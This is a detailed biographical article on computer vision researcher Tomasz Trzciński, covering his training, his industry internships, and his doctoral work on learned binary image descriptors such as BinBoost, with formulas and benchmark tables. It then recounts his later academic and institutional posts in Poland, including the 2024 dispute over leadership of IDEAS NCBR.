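# Tomasz Trzciński: studies, posts and research in computer vision

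## Where did Trzciński study, and what did he do at Telefónica, Qualcomm and Google?

Tomasz Trzciński is a Polish computer scientist who works on computer vision, the study of how computers can extract information from images. He is a full professor at Warsaw University of Technology, where he leads the Computer Vision Lab. The European Laboratory for Learning and Intelligent Systems (ELLIS), a research network, lists him as a fellow and unit director on its member page, *Tomasz Trzciński*. His best-known early work is BinBoost, a compact code for recognising small patches of an image, which he developed for his doctorate at EPFL, the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne. He has since worked largely on making neural networks more efficient. A recent Sektor 3.0 speaker page, *prof. dr hab. inż. Tomasz Trzciński*, lists him and his team as winners of a best paper award at the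 2025 NeurIPS conference, one of the main meetings in machine learning.

### Finding the same point in two photographs

Two photographs of the same church, taken from different corners of a square, may share almost no pixel values, even though the same window corner appears in both. Much of computer vision depends on matching such points between images. With enough matches, a program can tell that the pictures show the same building, work out where the cameras stood, or rebuild the façade in three dimensions. In his doctoral thesis, *Learning and Matching Binary Local Feature Descriptors*, Trzciński (2014) described this matching as one of the computational bottlenecks of a typical vision system.

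The usual method starts with a detector, an algorithm that picks out keypoints, which are spots such as corners and blobs that it is likely to find again in another picture. For the small patch of image around each keypoint, the program computes a local feature descriptor, a list of numbers that summarises the patch. It then pairs the keypoints whose descriptors are most similar. Because the program compares patches instead of summaries of the whole picture, it can still match half of the church when a parked van hides the other half. It is difficult to choose numbers that hardly change with the light, distance or angle but still differ between one window corner and the next. The simplest descriptor consists of the grey values of the pixels, which work well enough when the two views are nearly identical but poorly when the viewpoint or lighting changes more.

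The standard answer around 2010 was SIFT, the Scale Invariant Feature Transform, which the computer scientist David Lowe introduced in 1999. SIFT works with gradients, meaning the steepness and direction of the change from dark to light at each pixel. If L(x, y) is the brightness of the smoothed image at a pixel, the steepness there is

m(x, y) = √[ (L(x+1, y) − L(x−1, y))² + (L(x, y+1) − L(x, y−1))² ]

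and the direction is the angle whose tangent is the vertical difference divided by the horizontal one. The algorithm sorts the directions around the keypoint into 36 bins of ten degrees each, with steeper gradients counting for more, and takes the fullest bin as the main direction of the patch. It measures all other directions from there, so that a turned camera makes no difference. It then divides the patch into a grid of 4 × 4 cells and tallies the gradients of each cell in 8 directions. That gives 4 × 4 × 8 = 128 numbers, which the algorithm clips and rescales to offset changes in lighting.

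Those 128 floating-point numbers per keypoint were a lot for a phone of the period to store and compare. Trzciński puts SURF, a faster rival of SIFT with 64 numbers, at 256 bytes per descriptor, or four bytes a number. At the same precision, a SIFT descriptor takes 512 bytes, and a picture with a thousand keypoints takes about half a megabyte. Computing the Euclidean distance between two SIFT descriptors a and b, √Σ(aᵢ − bᵢ)², takes 128 subtractions and 128 multiplications, and matching every keypoint of one such picture against every keypoint of another takes a million of these comparisons. Sending the work to a server only partly solved the problem, since the mobile networks of the day could not handle a steady flow of megabytes. Phone cameras also had a narrow field of view. Arth and colleagues, in *Wide Area Localization on Mobile Phones*, put it at 50 to 60 degrees, much less than was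 common in vision research, and concluded that developers had to build for phones from the ground up.

A binary descriptor replaces the list of decimals with a string of zeros and ones. In BRIEF, by Michael Calonder and colleagues, each bit records which of two pixels in the patch is brighter, and the pixel positions are the same for every patch. With 256 such comparisons, the descriptor occupies 32 bytes, a sixteenth of the figure for SIFT. The distance between two strings is the Hamming distance, the number of positions in which they differ. For example, 10110010 and 10011010 differ in the third and fifth positions, so the distance is 2, and the two patches may well show the same spot. The distance between 10110010 and 01101001 is 6, so a match is unlikely. Computing the distance takes a processor very little work. Exclusive-or (XOR) puts a 1 wherever the strings differ, which gives 00101000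 for the first pair, and a single instruction, popcount, counts the ones.

BRIEF is less accurate, though, because comparing two pixels captures less about a patch than SIFT's tallies do. Trzciński judged that BRIEF and its successors worked well enough on collections of reasonable size but did worse than floating-point descriptors on very large ones. In his doctorate, he tried to close that gap. He had encountered the underlying problem earlier, as a master's student in Barcelona.

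### Poznań, Turin and Barcelona

The fullest account of Trzciński's early career is the curriculum vitae at the end of his doctoral thesis. He supplied the information himself, as he probably did for the later biographies, but the CV gives months and job titles, while the biographies give only years.

Trzciński studied at Poznań University of Technology and took an engineering degree in telecommunication in 2008. He also completed the first year of an economics course at Poznań University of Economics before moving abroad. He then earned two master's degrees through a double-degree scheme called MERIT, one in electronics engineering from Politecnico di Torino and one in research on information and communication technologies from Universitat Politècnica de Catalunya (UPC) in Barcelona. During these years he also programmed a web application at the Poznań Supercomputing and Networking Centre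 (June and July 2008) and managed an online backup product at Opero, a start-up in Gorzów Wielkopolski (July 2009 to August 2010).

Sources differ on the date of Trzciński's master's degree from Turin. His CV gives 2009 for Turin and 2010 for Barcelona, but later biographies date both degrees to 2010, such as AMLD's *Tomasz Trzciński*, a speaker page from the 2018 Applied Machine Learning Days at EPFL, and Warsaw University of Technology's *Tomasz Trzciński*, his staff page. The Barcelona date is secure because his master's thesis there is dated July 2010. For Turin, the CV is the older and more detailed source, and the biographies may treat the double degree as one award completed in 2010.

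### Telefónica: locating a phone from its camera picture

From January to July 2010, Trzciński was a research assistant in the Augmented Reality Group at Telefónica R&D, part of the Spanish telephone company, in Barcelona. Augmented reality on a phone means drawing labels over the live camera picture, such as the name of a restaurant over its door. Applications at the time relied on satellite positioning, a digital compass and motion sensors, whose errors could put a label on the wrong building. An alternative was to match the camera picture against photographs from known places.

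Trzciński (2010) described his share of that work in his master's thesis, *Towards precise outdoor localisation based on image recognition*, supervised by Ferran Marqués and Tomasz Adamek. Telefónica already had an image search engine whose central idea came from text search. The engine sorts descriptors into clusters, called visual words, and replaces each descriptor in a picture with the label of its nearest cluster. It can then find similar pictures much as a text search finds documents that share words, which is far quicker than comparing every descriptor with every other. Each shared word adds a vote for a reference picture. The engine groups the votes by the change in size and rotation they imply, so only matches that roughly agree on both add up. The company also had its own descriptor, DART, which consists of 68 numbers and was about four times as fast to compute as SURF.

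Two almost identical descriptors may fall on either side of a border between clusters and be assigned to different visual words, so the engine misses the match. To fix this, Trzciński adapted soft assignment, a method proposed by James Philbin and colleagues in which a descriptor counts towards several nearby words with different weights. This recovers lost matches but also lets in false ones, so he added a geometric check. The program estimates the shift, rotation and change of scale that would map one picture onto the other, and discards the matches that do not fit. In one of his examples, the last correct picture in the ranking scored 2.5 times as high as the first wrong one without the check, and 9.5 times as high with it.

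He assembled several collections of test pictures and measured the effect mainly by mean average precision (MAP), a score from 0 to 1 that is high when the right pictures rank near the top. The two additions together raised MAP by between 0.01 and 0.19. On photographs of Oxford with SIFT descriptors, for instance, it rose from 0.38 to 0.48. The gains tended to be larger when the visual words came from unrelated pictures, which matters outdoors, where scenes change and ideal training photographs can't be counted on. On one collection, with DART, the additions raised MAP from 0.47 to 0.67 with a generic vocabulary, but only from 0.75 to 0.78 with a vocabulary from the collection itself.

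In his CV, Trzciński says his work at Telefónica improved the quality of visual search by over 20%, but he doesn't name the measure. The results in his master's thesis support this figure as an average. The relative gain in mean average precision (MAP) averages about 23% across the thesis's thirty combinations of collection, descriptor and vocabulary, but individual gains range from 1% on an easy collection to 89% on a hard one where the starting score was very low.

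The additions also slowed the engine down. On an Intel Core2 Duo processor, an average query on one collection took 153 milliseconds before the changes and 345 after them. Trzciński reduced this to 246 milliseconds, with no loss of MAP, by checking only the 50 strongest matches. These times exclude extracting features from the picture. His tests measured how well the engine ranked pictures, so the results don't include the error in metres for a phone's position.

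A later paper, *Enhancing global positioning by image recognition* (Marimon Sanjuan, Adamek, Bonnin and colleagues, 2011), with Trzciński as fourth author, described a system in which a server compares a phone's camera picture with reference images of known location. Once it finds a match, the system combines the server's data with the phone's sensor readings to estimate the most probable location. The phone can then reposition its labels or start tracking from a better position. The CV lists the paper under the International Symposium on Mixed and Augmented Reality (ISMAR), but it was part of a workshop on large-scale outdoor augmented reality at the 2011 symposium. According to Trzciński, the search engine also had a commercial version on Catchoom's website.

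### Qualcomm and Google

He held his other two industry posts during his doctorate. From April to July 2012 he was a system engineering trainee in corporate research and development at the phone chip maker Qualcomm in San Diego. He designed algorithms for machine vision and augmented reality and gave presentations on computer vision and machine learning. The CV entry doesn't list any product or result from this work.

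From June to August 2013, Trzciński was a "Software Engineer Intern" in Google's Knowledge Search Infrastructure Team in Zürich, where he researched and implemented efficient vision algorithms for the company's image search. The task was similar to the one at Telefónica, but on a much larger scale. In his doctoral thesis, he uses Google's image search as his example of large-scale visual search. The most popular method he describes for such searches, visual words followed by a geometric check, is essentially the one he had worked on in Barcelona. He does not say whether Google put any of his algorithms into service.

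The usual descriptions of Trzciński's career are true, but a reader could easily mistake his three-month internship at Google and his traineeship at Qualcomm for staff jobs. The phrase on his staff page at Warsaw University of Technology is "he worked at Google in 2013", Sektor 3.0 uses nearly the same wording, and AMLD lists Telefónica, Qualcomm and Google under "professional appointments". Google later funded his research in Warsaw, separately from the internship.

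He took both posts while he was a research assistant at EPFL, from September 2010 to September 2014. The move to Lausanne followed directly from his work in Barcelona. At the end of his master's thesis, Trzciński concluded that the search engine was approaching saturation with the features it used, and that further gains might have to come from better local features. Two months later he joined EPFL's Computer Vision Laboratory, where local features became the subject of his doctorate.

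## What did his doctorate at EPFL contribute?

Trzciński wrote his thesis, *Learning and Matching Binary Local Feature Descriptors*, under Pascal Fua and Vincent Lepetit, and presented it on 25 August 2014. He wanted a binary descriptor with the accuracy of SIFT and the small size and fast comparison of BRIEF. Engineers had designed both by hand, but Trzciński had a program learn the descriptor from pairs of image patches labelled by whether they show the same spot. This work produced two descriptors, D-Brief and BinBoost. He also explained why the usual shortcuts for finding the nearest match in a large collection work poorly on binary strings.

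### BRIEF and D-Brief

Calonder, Lepetit, Fua and another colleague introduced BRIEF in 2010 without Trzciński, who was later the fourth of six authors on the longer 2012 journal article. BRIEF smooths an image patch, then compares the brightness of 256 pairs of pixels, which its designers chose at random, more densely towards the centre. ORB, one of several successors, rotates the pattern of pairs with the patch and keeps comparisons whose results vary widely and seldom duplicate each other.

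In D-Brief, which he and Lepetit published in 2012, every bit can draw on the whole patch instead of two pixels:

bᵢ = sign(wᵢ · x + τᵢ)

Here x is the patch as a list of 1,024 brightness values (32 × 32 pixels), wᵢ, called a projection, is a list of 1,024 weights, and τᵢ is a threshold. A BRIEF bit is roughly the special case with one weight of +1, one of −1 and zeros elsewhere. Training first adjusts the weights to give nearly equal weighted sums for two pictures of the same spot and very different sums for different spots, then sets the thresholds.

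Computing 32 such bits directly takes 32 × 1,024 = 32,768 multiplications per patch, which would cancel much of the speed advantage. Trzciński therefore approximated each projection by a combination of simple filters, such as averages over squares of 5 × 5 pixels. The program blurs the patch once and then reads each filter's response as a single value. With 64 filters per projection, one of the settings he tested, the 32 bits take 32 × 64 = 2,048 multiplications. The approximation made the sums less accurate, but this loss disappeared after thresholding.

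D-Brief uses only 32 bits, or four bytes, because longer versions did worse. The training ranks the projections from most to least informative, but the Hamming distance counts every bit equally, so the weaker projections mostly add noise.

### How BinBoost computes one bit

BinBoost uses boosting, a way of training that adds up many weak yes-or-no rules, one after another, into one strong rule. Trzcinski, Christoudias and colleagues, in *Boosting Binary Keypoint Descriptors*, presented it at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2013. (His papers of the period print his name without the accent.)

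Each weak rule, or weak learner, concerns one rectangle R of the patch, one direction e out of eight, and a threshold T. At each pixel m, the brightness gradient has a direction o(m). The pixel contributes max(0, cos(e − o(m))), which is 1 if the gradient points exactly along e and 0 if it is at a right angle or points away. The program adds up these contributions over the rectangle and divides by the total for all eight directions. The result, φ, is the share of the rectangle's gradients that run roughly in direction e. The weak learner then gives

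h(x) = +1 if φ ≤ T, and −1 otherwise.

One bit is the sign of a weighted sum of K such answers:

C(x) = sign(b₁h₁(x) + b₂h₂(x) + … + b_K h_K(x))

In an invented example, three weak learners have the weights 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2. For a patch showing a window corner, they output +1, −1 and +1, so the weighted sum is 0.8 − 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.5 and the bit is 1. In a second photograph of the same corner, the light has changed and the third output flips to −1. The sum falls to 0.1, but it is still positive, so the bit stays 1. A patch from a different part of the wall gives −1, −1 and +1, so the sum is −1.1 and the bit is 0. The bit can therefore stay the same when a learner with a low weight makes an error, whereas a BRIEF bit depends on a single comparison. The real descriptor has 128 weak learners for each of its 64 bits, 8,192 in all.

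### Training each bit to correct the earlier ones

The training has to choose the rectangles, directions, thresholds and weights. For every pair of patches xₙ and yₙ there is a label lₙ, which is +1 if they match and −1 if they don't. With the bits written as +1 and −1, the quantity to minimise is the exponential loss

L = Σₙ exp(−γ · lₙ · Σ_d C_d(xₙ) C_d(yₙ))

The product C_d(xₙ)C_d(yₙ) is +1 where the two strings agree and −1 where they differ, so the inner sum over 64 bits is 64 minus twice the Hamming distance. If the strings differ in 10 bits, the sum is 44, which adds almost nothing to the loss for a matching pair but adds exp(44γ), a heavy penalty, for a non-matching pair. The constant γ sets how steeply the penalty rises.

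There are too many combinations of 8,192 weak learners to search them all, so the algorithm builds the descriptor one bit at a time. Before adding each bit, it weights every pair by its loss under the bits so far. After the first bit, a matching pair has weight exp(γ) if its bits differ and exp(−γ) if they agree. The next bit therefore reduces the loss most by correctly handling the pairs that earlier bits got wrong.

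For each bit, ordinary boosting first selects 128 weak learners on the reweighted pairs. The sign function then stands in the way of finding the weights b, because it jumps from −1 to +1 and has no useful slope. Trzcinski and colleagues replaced it with the sum inside it. The problem then becomes to find the b of length 1 that maximises bᵀMb, where

M = Σₙ lₙ Wₙ h(xₙ) h(yₙ)ᵀ

and Wₙ is the weight of pair n. This is a standard problem in linear algebra, whose solution is the eigenvector of M with the largest eigenvalue. It is not the best possible bit for the original problem, but later bits can make up for some of its errors.

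Trzciński and the same co-authors published a floating-point predecessor of BinBoost at the NIPS conference in 2012. It built on Gregory Shakhnarovich's earlier method, which scored two patches by a weighted count of the weak learners that gave the same output for both. Many of the learners that boosting chose this way were redundant. The 2012 version also weighted each pair of different learners, which allowed it to compress 512 outputs into 64 floating-point numbers. These were accurate but slow to compare.

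*Learning Image Descriptors with Boosting*, the 2015 journal version by Trzcinski, Christoudias and Lepetit, put both descriptors into one framework and named the floating-point one FPBoost. In one comparison in the thesis, thresholding FPBoost's numbers to zeros and ones raised its error rate from 14.7% to 32.3%, while BinBoost, with the same number of bits, had an error rate of only 16.9%.

### What the tests found

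Trzciński tested the descriptors on three public sets of patches from photographs of the Statue of Liberty, Notre Dame and Yosemite. He trained on 200,000 pairs from one set, half of them matching, and tested on 100,000 pairs from another. He measured the 95% error rate, which is the share of non-matching pairs the program accepts when its distance limit is just loose enough to accept 95% of the matching pairs. For example, with Yosemite for training and Notre Dame for testing, BinBoost wrongly accepted 14.5% of the non-matching pairs, or about 7,300 of 50,000, while SIFT accepted about 14,000.

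The table gives figures from Trzciński's thesis. Where there are two error rates, there is one for each possible training set. The times are for describing 1,000 keypoints and for comparing them with 1,000 others, on a desktop processor of the period. Sizes assume one byte per decimal number, which is enough for SIFT and makes its size 128 bytes.

| Descriptor | Size (bytes) | Error, Notre Dame | Error, Liberty | Error, Yosemite | Describing (ms) | Matching (ms) |
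|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BinBoost, 64 bits | 8 | 14.5–16.9% | 20.5–21.7% | 19.0–22.9% | 96.9 | 3.4 |
| FPBoost | 64 | 14.7–14.8% | 17.9–22.4% | 15.9–20.9% | 195.6 | 86.2 |
| SIFT | 128 | 28.1% | 36.3% | 29.2% | 1,021.8 | 173.6 |
| D-Brief | 4 | 43.1–44.0% | 51.3–53.4% | 46.2–47.3% | 7.2 | 1.8 |
| ORB | 32 | 48.0% | 56.3% | not given | 18.7 | 7.4 |
| BRIEF | 32 | 54.6% | 59.2% | 55.0% | 6.9 | 7.4 |

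BinBoost beat SIFT on these patches with a sixteenth of the memory. A binary descriptor by Karen Simonyan and colleagues did about as well with the same eight bytes, and their floating-point version did better still. BinBoost took about fourteen times as long to compute as BRIEF. BRIEF was much faster overall for a single pair of images, so BinBoost made more sense for systems that compute a descriptor once and compare it many times.

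Other results in the thesis show that the improvement in accuracy came from learning which features to use and from switching to gradients, while the weighted sums mainly made the string shorter. With Liberty for training and Notre Dame for testing, BRIEF's random comparisons had an error of 54.6%. Boosting reduced the error to 34.7% when it chose 256 brightness comparisons, and to 16.0% when it chose 256 gradient rules. Cutting those 256 bits to 64 raised the error to 29.6%, but it was 16.9% when each of the 64 bits came from a weighted sum of 128 weak learners.

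The 64-bit BinBoost's advantage shrank outside the patch sets, on pictures less like its training data. In a search test on UKBench, which has four photographs of each of 2,600 objects, it ranked a correct picture first in 69.0% of searches, compared with 68.2% for SIFT and 68.6% for BRIEF. These differences are within the spread between test runs. A 256-bit version reached 79.2%, but took 231 milliseconds to describe 1,000 keypoints.

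Trzciński also trained the same algorithm on photographs of faces, where the weak learners were concentrated around the eyes and mouth. Its error rate was 66.9%, which is still poor but lower than the 95.3% of a widely used face descriptor.

### Thick boundaries

Even with fast comparisons, a program can't check a new descriptor against every one of several million. Approximate nearest-neighbour search saves time by sorting the collection in advance. One common method, hierarchical k-means, groups the descriptors around centres, then repeatedly splits each group in the same way. The search follows the nearest centre at each level and skips the rest. This works as long as most descriptors are clearly nearer to one centre than to another.

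Trzcinski, Lepetit and Fua (2011), in *Thick Boundaries in Binary Space and Their Influence on Nearest-Neighbor Search*, showed that binary strings often violate this condition. In ordinary three-dimensional space, the points equally far from two centres form a plane, which has no volume, so a random point almost never falls on it. But if two binary centres differ in four positions, with 0000 in one and 1111 in the other, a string is equally far from both when it has two zeros and two ones there. Six of the 16 possible patterns meet this requirement (0011, 0101, 0110, 1001, 1010 and 1100), or 37.5%. The remaining positions add the same amount to both distances, so this share is the same however long the strings are.

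In general, for two centres that differ in an even number D of positions, the share of all strings on the boundary is

C(D, D/2) / 2^D ≈ √(2/(πD))

where C(D, D/2) is the number of ways to choose half of the D positions. The share is 50% for D = 2 and still about 10% for D = 64. If D is odd, no string is exactly halfway, but many are only one bit closer to one centre than to the other. A search method has to assign all these strings to one side more or less arbitrarily, and a query may then go down the wrong branch.

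The formula counts all possible strings equally, but real descriptors are unevenly spread, so the researchers also measured the effect on real data. They converted 500,000 SIFT descriptors from photographs of Venice into 128-bit strings. At about 0.2 milliseconds per query, hierarchical k-means found the true nearest neighbour 94% of the time for the original descriptors and 82% for the binary ones. When the cluster centres also had to be binary, the rate fell to 32%.

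Both of their remedies repeatedly divide the collection at random. Parc-trees builds many separate trees with randomly chosen descriptors as centres, so a query that misses a neighbour across a boundary in one tree may still find it in another. Uniform LSH is a form of locality-sensitive hashing, which files strings under the values of a few of their bits, say 16, and repeats this with different bits in dozens of tables. The program compares a query only with strings filed under the same values.

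Parc-trees found the nearest neighbour 91% of the time and Uniform LSH 93%. Existing hashing with purely random bits already reached 92%, so the new element, using all bit positions about equally often, added little. The explanation of the failure was more original. The repeated tables and trees used more memory. On aerial photographs of Marseille and Zwolle, with about 400,000 keypoints each, the approach made matching 20 times faster than exhaustive comparison, at 95% accuracy.

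### How BinBoost fared in later comparisons

Markuš, Pandžić and Ahlberg (2015) questioned whether boosting was necessary. They generated 1,024 random brightness comparisons of the kind used in BRIEF and searched for the best 256. Their method starts with a random selection, swaps one comparison for another, and keeps the swap if the descriptor separates matching from non-matching pairs better. It had a lower error than boosting in four of six combinations of training and test set, and its error was less than 0.6 percentage points higher in the other two. Boosting had the advantage of being tuned on the test data. The search took 175 seconds, compared with 927 for boosting.

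The result applies to choosing single comparisons and is weak evidence about the full BinBoost, which uses 128 gradient rules per bit and had error rates less than half as high. Markuš and colleagues' second experiment is harder to dismiss. They used their search to build a descriptor from another type of feature and compared it with the released 256-bit BinBoost on four image collections. Their descriptor retrieved more correct pictures on all four, with 58.9% against 43.6% on part of UKBench, and took about a fifth of the time to compute.

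In three-dimensional reconstruction, the results depended on the scene. Fan, Kong and colleagues, including Fua, rebuilt scenes from photographs with different combinations of detector and descriptor in *A Performance Evaluation of Local Features for Image-Based 3D Reconstruction* (2017). On easy scenes with rich texture, BinBoost with keypoints from BRISK, another binary method, was the best binary combination and about as good as the best floating-point one. It lost that lead on six more complex scenes, and floating-point descriptors were clearly ahead on large collections of Internet photographs. The team also found exhaustive comparison impractical even for binary strings, so they used locality-sensitive hashing, the family of methods that includes Uniform LSH.

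Trzciński later criticised the way he had trained BinBoost. *BinGAN* (Zieba, El-Gaaly and colleagues, 2018), with Trzciński as last author, states that learning from labelled pairs "substantially limits" the use of such descriptors for new tasks. The BinGAN method needs no labels. It trains two neural networks against each other, one to produce artificial patches and one to distinguish them from real ones, and takes its binary string from inside the second network. An extra training term makes distances between these 256-bit strings resemble distances in a much larger layer of the same network.

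Learning without labels reduced accuracy. Averaged over the six combinations of patch sets, BinGAN had an error of 30.8%, close to SIFT's 31.2%, while BinBoost had 19.2% with a quarter of the bits. The best result in the comparison by Zieba and colleagues came from Binary L2-Net, a neural network that did learn from labels. Other researchers had introduced it in 2017, and its average error was 4.1% with 32 bytes. By 2018, BinBoost was well behind on the benchmark where it had done best.

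In 2014, Trzciński saw neural networks as a likely next step. Neural descriptors then took several orders of magnitude longer to compute than their competitors, which made them impractical for the phones he had in mind. He also noted that BinBoost was close to a two-layer neural network, with the weak learners as the first layer and their weighted sums as the second.

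## Which university, company and institute posts has he held since 2014?

Trzciński moved from Lausanne to Warsaw University of Technology, where he has worked since 2015. He has held his other posts at the same time. He was chief scientist of the software company Tooploox and, from 2020 to 2023, an associate professor at Jagiellonian University in Kraków. From 2022 he headed a research group at IDEAS NCBR, a state-owned AI company. By November 2026 he was research and development director of the IDEAS Research Institute, which the government founded after a dispute over who should run IDEAS NCBR.

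### Degree, title and post in Warsaw

He started at Warsaw University of Technology as an assistant professor in the Division of Computer Graphics, part of the Institute of Computer Science. NEXT Canada's *Tomasz Trzcinski*, an undated speaker biography, gives the date and rank. They fit his staff page, which lists courses in digital image processing and algorithm analysis from 2015. The university dates his habilitation to 2020 and names him as head of the Computer Vision Lab, but doesn't give the year he took over.

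The Polish system separates degrees, titles and university posts, a distinction that is lost when his posts are translated as assistant, associate and full professor. Universities and research institutes award the habilitation, a degree above the doctorate, for research done since the doctorate. The President of the Republic grants the title of professor, and its holder keeps it regardless of employer. A university can employ someone without the title as a "university professor", usually translated as associate professor, but the post of full professor requires the title.

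In June 2022, IDEAS NCBR (2022) introduced Trzciński as a "habilitated doctor" and a professor at two universities, but he did not yet hold the title of professor. President Andrzej Duda conferred it in 2024, in the discipline of technical computer science and telecommunications, as IDEAS NCBR (2024) reported on 22 August. The company congratulated him as its third "full professor". Four months later, its article *Tomasz Trzciński is ELLIS Fellow* (2024) still called him an associate professor at Warsaw University of Technology. Either the university promoted him some time after he received the title, or the company reused an old biography. His staff page now lists him as a full professor, without a date.

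### Kraków, visits abroad and CERN

Trzciński belonged to the Department of Machine Learning at Jagiellonian University. His Warsaw staff page gives the years as 2020 to 2023. Jagiellonian University's page *dr hab. Tomasz Trzciński* is consistent with those years. It lists two grants he headed in Kraków, both called *ML2Mind: from machine learning to mind understanding*. The first began in June 2021 and the second ended in August 2023.

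His link with Kraków began before he took the post. He lists a project at Jagiellonian University from 2019 to 2023 on bio-inspired neural networks, which borrow ideas from the brain, but doesn't describe his role. The Foundation for Polish Science funded it under TEAM-NET, its programme for networks of research teams. He published with Jacek Tabor, Przemysław Spurek and others in Kraków from 2020, and the university's list of his papers continues to 2025, two years after he left the post.

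The evidence for his visits abroad is weaker because it comes only from his staff page and speaker biographies. The staff page lists him as a visiting scholar at Stanford University in 2017 and at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore in 2019 and 2024. Sektor 3.0 gives the same years but calls him a "visiting professor". NEXT Canada puts Stanford in 2019 and Nanyang in 2017, but probably swapped the years, since his biography on the Infoshare conference site also puts Stanford in 2017. It is unclear how long he stayed at either university.

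Trzciński is also a member of the ALICE collaboration at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. ALICE is an experiment at the Large Hadron Collider that studies the matter formed when heavy atomic nuclei collide. Researchers join the collaboration through their home institutions, so membership doesn't make him a CERN employee. He was involved by 2016, when he had a three-year grant to develop machine learning methods for checking the quality of the experiment's data and displaying the results.

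### Tooploox, Comixify and Google's grants

Tooploox is a software company from Wrocław, founded in 2012, that builds AI products for other businesses. Infoshare introduced Trzciński as Tooploox's chief scientist and co-owner, and NEXT Canada introduced him as its chief scientist and partner, leading a team of machine learning researchers and engineers. Sektor 3.0's claim that he co-founded the company is doubtful. It does not appear in the earlier biographies, and he was still a doctoral student in Lausanne in 2012. Solvd (2025) calls Pawel Solyga the founder and chief executive.

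Solvd, a consulting and software company based in California, now calls Trzciński its chief scientist. It bought Tooploox, which had almost 200 staff, in a deal it announced on 4 June 2025. Solvd acquired all the shares, according to *Siguler Guff backed Solvd Inc. acquires Tooploox*, a note by Wardyński & Partners, the law firm that advised the buyer. Trzciński's co-ownership of Tooploox must have ended by then, if he still had a stake. Solvd's announcement doesn't mention him, so it gives no date for his new title. His staff page still lists him as chief scientist at Tooploox.

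Trzciński's start-up Comixify grew out of his university work. According to his Infoshare biography, he leads the team of students at Warsaw University of Technology behind Comixify.ai. He spoke at the conference in May 2019 about turning videos into comics. His staff page now lists him as a co-founder of Comixify and describes it as a start-up that uses machine learning for video editing. Neither source gives a founding date or any figures for the business.

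Google supported his research in Warsaw with three grants. The first, in 2016 and 2017, came through Project Tango, an augmented reality system for phones with special depth sensors. It funded work on faster and more accurate nearest-neighbour search for binary descriptors, the topic of his "thick boundaries" paper. The other two came under ARCore, Google's later system for ordinary phones. One funded work on detecting stable keypoints with neural networks (2018 to 2019), and the other on using images to locate a camera (2019 to 2020), which had been his subject at Telefónica.

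Most of the other grants on his staff page came from Polish public funds. The table shows the main ones, apart from TEAM-NET. The page doesn't list amounts or separate the grants he headed from those he took part in.

| Years | Funder | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 2016–2019 | National Science Centre | Checking and displaying data from ALICE |
| 2020–2021 | Warsaw University of Technology | Particle physics and machine learning in ALICE |
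| 2020–2021 | Warsaw University of Technology | Binary representations for networks that keep learning new tasks |
| 2020–2023 | Microsoft Research (doctoral scholarship) | Realistic images of people from partial information |
| 2021–2024 | National Science Centre | Generative models for networks that keep learning |
| 2022–2026 | National Science Centre | Continual learning without labelled data |
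| 2023–2027 | National Science Centre | Networks that adjust their computation to the input |
| 2023–2027 | National Science Centre | Real-time 3D reconstruction from video |

He also had smaller university grants to study topics such as how viral videos spread (2015) and how to predict premature birth from ultrasound images (2019).

### IDEAS NCBR and ELLIS Unit Warsaw

The National Centre for Research and Development (NCBR), a state agency that funds applied research, set up the company IDEAS NCBR to do research in AI and the digital economy. Its founding is usually dated to 2021, although its first accounts start on 23 December 2020. Piotr Sankowski, an algorithms researcher at the University of Warsaw, was its president from 2021 to 2024, according to his European Research Council profile, *Piotr Sankowski*.

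IDEAS NCBR announced on 21 June 2022 that Trzciński would head its third research group, after those of Sankowski and the cryptographer Stefan Dziembowski. The group was to work on computer vision, especially models that need less computation and energy. Trzciński said he wanted to combine new vision algorithms with sustainable technology, "consistent with the zero waste concept". He was recruiting team leaders, postdoctoral researchers and doctoral students. By August 2024 the company called his group "Zero-waste machine learning in Computer Vision".

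He also directs ELLIS Unit Warsaw, the local branch of the European research network. The unit joined in November 2023 as the first in Poland, with IDEAS NCBR as its host, according to ELLIS (2025). By February 2025 it had 13 researchers. Trzciński was its director by August 2024, but his role in founding it is less clear because IDEAS NCBR credited the initiative to the company as a whole. He said the unit's long-term goal was to connect business and academia in Poland and become known abroad for research on sustainability. With Bartosz Zieliński and Bartłomiej Twardowski, he carried out the unit's part of ELIAS, a European Union project on AI and sustainability.

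IDEAS NCBR reported on 18 December 2024 that Trzciński had become a Fellow, the highest rank in the ELLIS network. ELLIS chose its new members from more than 200 applicants, bringing its total to 561 fellows and scholars in 23 countries. Fellows advise the network and help supervise its doctoral students.

### The dispute over Sankowski's replacement

Sources give different dates for Sankowski's replacement because it took three months. TVP World, the English-language channel of Poland's public broadcaster, dates it to June 2024. His term ended that month, according to *Organizacja oraz funkcjonowanie Narodowego Centrum Badań i Rozwoju, a także powołanych spółek* (2026), an audit of NCBR and its companies by the country's Supreme Audit Office (NIK). A vice-president then ran IDEAS NCBR. The supervisory board opened a competition on 19 July, and two people applied, Sankowski and Grzegorz Borowik,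 a professor at the state research institute NASK. The board chose Borowik on 25 September, and he took office on 1 October, according to IDEAS NCBR (2024).

NCBR had received a warning five days before the vote. According to NIK, six of the company's eleven group and team leaders, and five of the eight members of its scientific council, said they saw no way to keep working with the company under the other candidate. NCBR's director later objected that the warning was an unsigned Word document with disorderly scans of e-mails. NIK replied that NCBR could have checked before the decision whether it was genuine.

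In response to the result, researchers with grants from the European Research Council appealed to the government. On 3 October, Ciemerych-Litwinienko, Dragan and Drobniak (2024) supported them in an open letter with 38 other recipients of awards and scholarships from the weekly *Polityka*. The letter was mainly about the budget of the National Science Centre, but the signatories also asked the prime minister and the science minister to explain and reverse the decision on Sankowski. Sankowski said that all the team leaders were "outraged by the result of this competition".

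The science ministry replied that the procedure had been "competitive and transparent". A deputy minister added that the company had lost 28 million zloty (about €6.5 million) in 2023 and had hardly any revenue. The researchers answered that the company's purpose was long-term research, not profit.

NIK's findings support parts of both cases. There was an open competition with two candidates, and NCBR found nothing irregular in it. However, the record of the proceedings contained no assessment, scores or ranking of the candidates, and nobody recorded or took minutes of the interviews. NIK concluded that this made the choice less transparent.

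IDEAS NCBR did make a loss, but that is a poor measure of how well Sankowski ran the company. NCBR financed it mostly by paying in capital, which doesn't count as revenue, so almost everything the company spent appeared in its accounts as a loss. In 2023 its operating costs and its loss were both about 29 million zloty. The costs were 87% of the planned amount, and the workforce doubled that year to 163. The loss rose to 35 million zloty in 2024, when Sankowski was president for only the first half of the year.

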